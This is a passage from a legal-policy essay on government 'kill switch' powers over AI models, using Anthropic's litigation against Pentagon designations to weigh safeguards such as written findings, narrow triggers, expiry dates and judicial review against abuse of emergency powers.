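On 18 November, the administration urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's suit, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

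### Favourites, enemies and long emergencies

Anthropic had unusually good evidence of motive because the President and the Secretary had posted insults about it online. A more discreet official could have cited an ordinary technical incident. Under the Kill Switch Act's broad definition of an incident, an official could easily wait for a disfavoured company's next small failure and then claim that the failure alone would have led to the order.

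Protecting a favoured company is harder to challenge because, under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If two developers had identical incidents and the Secretary stopped only one, that developer could sue for unequal treatment, but a hospital at risk from the other developer's model probably could not force the Secretary to act. The 2024 model law would partly fill this gap by letting a second official challenge the agency's head for being too lenient.

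A state of emergency can also outlast its cause. Under the National Emergencies Act, a President can renew an emergency every year, and Presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 ever since. Congress can end an emergency by resolution, but the President can veto it, as Trump did twice in 2019 over his border-wall emergency. The 2024 model law's one-year limit is a better default, though thezvi's summary mentions no rule against declaring a new emergency the next day. Congress could require new facts for a second declaration, as the FRONTIER Act does for repeated provisional orders.

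### Which safeguards would help

The Anthropic case is a useful test of safeguards because the law Lin applied already contained several. It defined the risk and required consultation, a written finding that no milder measure would do, and notice to Congress. The Pentagon produced the finding and sent the letters to Congress, but nothing in the record described any milder measures it had considered. These duties did not prevent the abuse, but they left a thin paper record that Lin could compare with what officials had said and done. This is a good reason to require officials to write down their reasons when they act.

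Fixed triggers help prevent abuse only if they are narrow. Officials would find it hard to fake a trigger of ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but they could interpret a word such as "manipulate" broadly. Expiry dates also help, because officials have to justify the order again with newer evidence. Both Pentagon designations took effect immediately, and the one Lin struck down had no end date.

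Independent panels are less dependable than they sound. The 2024 draft's judges would owe their posts to an agency head whom the President appoints, and the Supreme Court has recently made it easier for Presidents to remove officials who were supposed to be independent. Federal judges would be a stronger check because they have life tenure. Congress could follow the model of surveillance law, which lets the Attorney General start emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately but requires an application to a special court within seven days. Similarly, an official could be allowed to stop an AI model at once, with the order lapsing after a week unless a judge approved it.

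A court victory may be worth little if it comes late. Anthropic got its first injunction 27 days after the announcements, and a complete shutdown of that length would cost Developer A about $52 million in sales. Judges may also hesitate to intervene when the government cites a war. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the second designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during an active conflict.

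thezvi argues for writing the power into law because governments will use it anyway, and the June order supports his prediction. He adds that elections are the democratic control on such a power, but a company that officials shut down could go bankrupt before the next election. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that days before that order, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had himself argued for a government power to stop models, with guardrails against arbitrary use.

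Writing the power into law also has a drawback, because it moves the President from *Youngstown*'s "zone of twilight" to the category where presidential power is strongest. If the older powers stay available, an official can choose whichever law has the fewest limits. The Pentagon used two procurement laws against Anthropic at once. The argument for a written power therefore depends on making it the only lawful route for that kind of order. The FRONTIER Act would do this for imminent catastrophic risks, but the Kill Switch Act would leave the other routes open.
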